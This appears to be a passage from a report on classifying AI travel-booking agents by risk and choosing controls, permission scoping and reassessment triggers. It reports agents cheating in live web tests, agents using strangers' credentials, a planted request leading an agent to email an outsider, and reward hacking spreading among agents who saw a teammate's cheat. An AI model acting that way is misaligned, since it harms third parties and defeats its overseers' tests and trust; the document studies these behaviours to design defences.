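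The open test becomes the most dangerous version when the team considers harm to outsiders. The agent can reserve seats on any airline, fill in forms on any site and look for weaknesses in sites whose owners never agreed to a test. Its developers won't see any of this until the next day. If Gray Swan's rates carried over, the agent would cheat in 8 of 1,000 runs with Astra and 628 of 1,000 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Not all of that cheating would harm outsiders, but nothing outside the model would prevent such harm.

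The buyer can also inconvenience an airline, such as by holding too many seats. But it can reach only three airlines, and each can identify and block the responsible account. This ranking depends on the short list of permitted sites. If the buyer could use the whole web, it could do everything to strangers that the open test can, and its working credentials might let it do more.

Some published rules would not capture the difference between the open test and the buyer. AWS's test puts both in scope 3, because both change things without a person's approval. Meta's Rule of Two allows the open test, which has no private data, but would not let the buyer work unsupervised if any of the text it reads is untrustworthy. A company that used only Meta's rule would put its strictest controls on the buyer and might approve the open test with little discussion.

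### Controls for each version

The most important controls belong outside the agent, in what AWS calls a "security box," where they work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

The sealed test depends on its network being closed. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox should try to contact outside addresses, and the run should start only if every attempt fails. The company should patch the host machine and delete the virtual machine afterwards. This version needs few other restrictions, and developers can let the agent make mistakes.

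The open test should probably not run in its present form. If the developers only want to see whether the agent can complete a booking, they can ask an airline for a practice website. If they need live pages, the harness can block form submissions and limit how many pages the agent requests. A person, or an automated monitor that can pause the run, should watch it live. The instructions should tell the agent that it is using real websites, and the agent should have a working way to give up.

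The reading agent needs a harness that can only fetch pages, because an instruction not to submit forms could fail. The agent could also leak data through the web addresses it requests, so its input should not include the traveller's name or passport number. A separate search tool can build the addresses for fare searches from a fixed set of fields. The traveller should confirm the price and number of stops on the seller's site before paying.

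The buying agent needs an enforced cap on its total spending, in miles as well as money. A broker can hold the login and accept bookings only for named passengers. The traveller can confirm each purchase on a phone that the agent cannot control. The broker should also limit how many seats the agent can hold at once, to protect the airlines.

| Version | What would raise a category | What would lower a category |
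|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | A connection to a package server, or a model that might escape the sandbox | Nothing, as both categories are already low |
| Open test | A working login or card would raise the risk to the owner | A practice website would lower the risk to third parties |
| Reader | A mailbox or login would raise the risk to the owner, and form submission would raise the risk to third parties | Stored pages and an invented trip would lower the risk to the owner |
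| Buyer | Access to the whole web would raise the risk to third parties | An enforced cap on money and miles, with locked account settings, would lower the risk to the owner |

A control should lower an agent's category only after the team has tested the control. For example, the team could try to make the buyer spend $701 and check that the payment fails.

### How a correct classification becomes wrong

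The buyer's category can become wrong over time because agents tend to accumulate access. Someone adds a hotel account for one trip and a mailbox for another, then forgets to remove them. Unused access rarely causes a visible problem, so people have little reason to remove it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows.

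Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this. At each step t, they compare the permissions an agent can use, A_t, with those the step requires, P*_t, and count the excess:

CSE = Σ |A_t \ P*_t|

Capability-step exposure (CSE) is the number of unnecessary permissions an agent has at each step, added up over all steps. Suppose the travel agent reads a passport file, pays for a ticket and emails the itinerary, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at every step, so its CSE is 6. If it receives each permission when needed but never loses any, its CSE is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, its CSE is 0.

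In 12 simulated workflows, the averages were 26, 13 and 0 for these three methods, and 117 for an agent with every permission available in its field. Granting permissions later halved the total exposure but did not remove access the agent had finished using, which requires taking permissions away. Yu and colleagues also gave a small model an email task and planted a request to send a second message to an outsider. The message went out in all nine attacked runs where the permission persisted and in none of the three where it had expired. The agent completed its ordinary steps in every run.

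This was a small test, and the expiring permissions relied on perfect knowledge of what each step required. That knowledge isn't available for a travel agent that chooses its own route. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a more practical version, in which software reads each new task and works out the permissions it needs. It argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. That is true of the company's own credentials, but agents in the 2026 incidents found and used credentials belonging to strangers.

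A new model can also make an agent's category wrong, even if nothing else changes. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, but it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also seen no clear need to tell well-trained models not to deceive people online. A company's record should name the model version as well as the product, because a supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name.

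Other classifications are wrong from the start because they rely on an untested boundary. A company that took the six answers from Anthropic's prompts, which ruled out internet access, would have classified an open test as sealed.

### When agents combine

A team may classify two agents correctly but misjudge the system they form. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier among its members, which is a sensible minimum but can be too low. For example, if an agent that reads reviews can pass free text to an agent with a payment card, a hostile review can reach the second agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the broader point that an agent's reach includes what it can cause other agents to do. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access.

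Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, so they could pass every test only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

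Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats but left them in the shared record, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may differ for other work. But an agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more once it can read its teammates' work.

For a group of travel agents, this means removing forbidden shortcuts from shared notes instead of only marking them wrong. It may also help to start each trip in a new session. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

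### When to classify an agent again

Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. The 2026 incidents suggest further triggers, each relevant to particular questions.

| Trigger | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Its behaviour and capability, and whether the sandbox still contains it |
| A new tool or website | What the agent reads, contacts and can change |
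| A new login, card or store of saved memory | What the agent holds, and what that lets it change |
| Fewer human approvals | What it can change, and how fast someone can stop it |
| Another agent that shares its files or messages | All six questions, for the two agents together |
| An alert, a near-miss or a task that proves impossible | All six questions |
| Three months without any known change | Network connections and unused permissions |

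Three months is only a suggestion, and a company might choose a shorter period for the buyer than for the reader.

Restrictions can take effect before the new assessment is finished. AWS recommends systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when they detect a security event. For example, if the buyer tries to book for an unknown passenger, software could make it ask for approval before every action while someone investigates. AWS also recommends starting agents with little autonomy and expanding it gradually. Tightening controls based on weak evidence is safer than loosening them, because an unnecessary approval request usually does less harm than a mistaken purchase.

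### Are fixed categories too coarse?

Any small set of categories will group together agents that differ in important ways, which is one argument for Huang's proposal to add more dimensions to AWS's four scopes. The worst-answer rule makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues give a 3 to any agent that reaches third-party systems, so taken literally, the rule would put the open test, the reader and the buyer all in the highest tier. A company might then require board approval for an agent that only looks up fares. Liu and colleagues discuss a related objection, that their framework could discourage useful but risky products, such as the software Britain's National Health Service uses to take notes during consultations.

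They reply that early attention to a serious risk helps a product last, because developers can build in protections from the start. This is plausible for medical software, but it doesn't justify treating the reader like the buyer.

A better defence of categories is that companies have too many agents to design controls for each one. Crowell cites a prediction by the research company Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Only 13% of organisations believe they govern their agents adequately now. If a specialist spent half an hour on each of the 150,000 agents, the work would take 75,000 hours, or about 40 people for a year. A company can instead classify each standard set-up once and apply the result to every agent that uses it, as long as software checks that the agents' permissions and model versions are the same.

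Categories also help people who have to act quickly. An engineer who receives an alert at 3 a.m. can decide whether to pause the agent immediately more quickly from a label such as "high risk to third parties" than from a list of twelve scores. The detailed answers should remain in the record for whoever designs the controls. That person can use the category to set the minimum controls, such as live monitoring for every agent that poses a high risk to third parties, and the six answers to decide whether a particular agent also needs a spending cap or a shorter list of websites.
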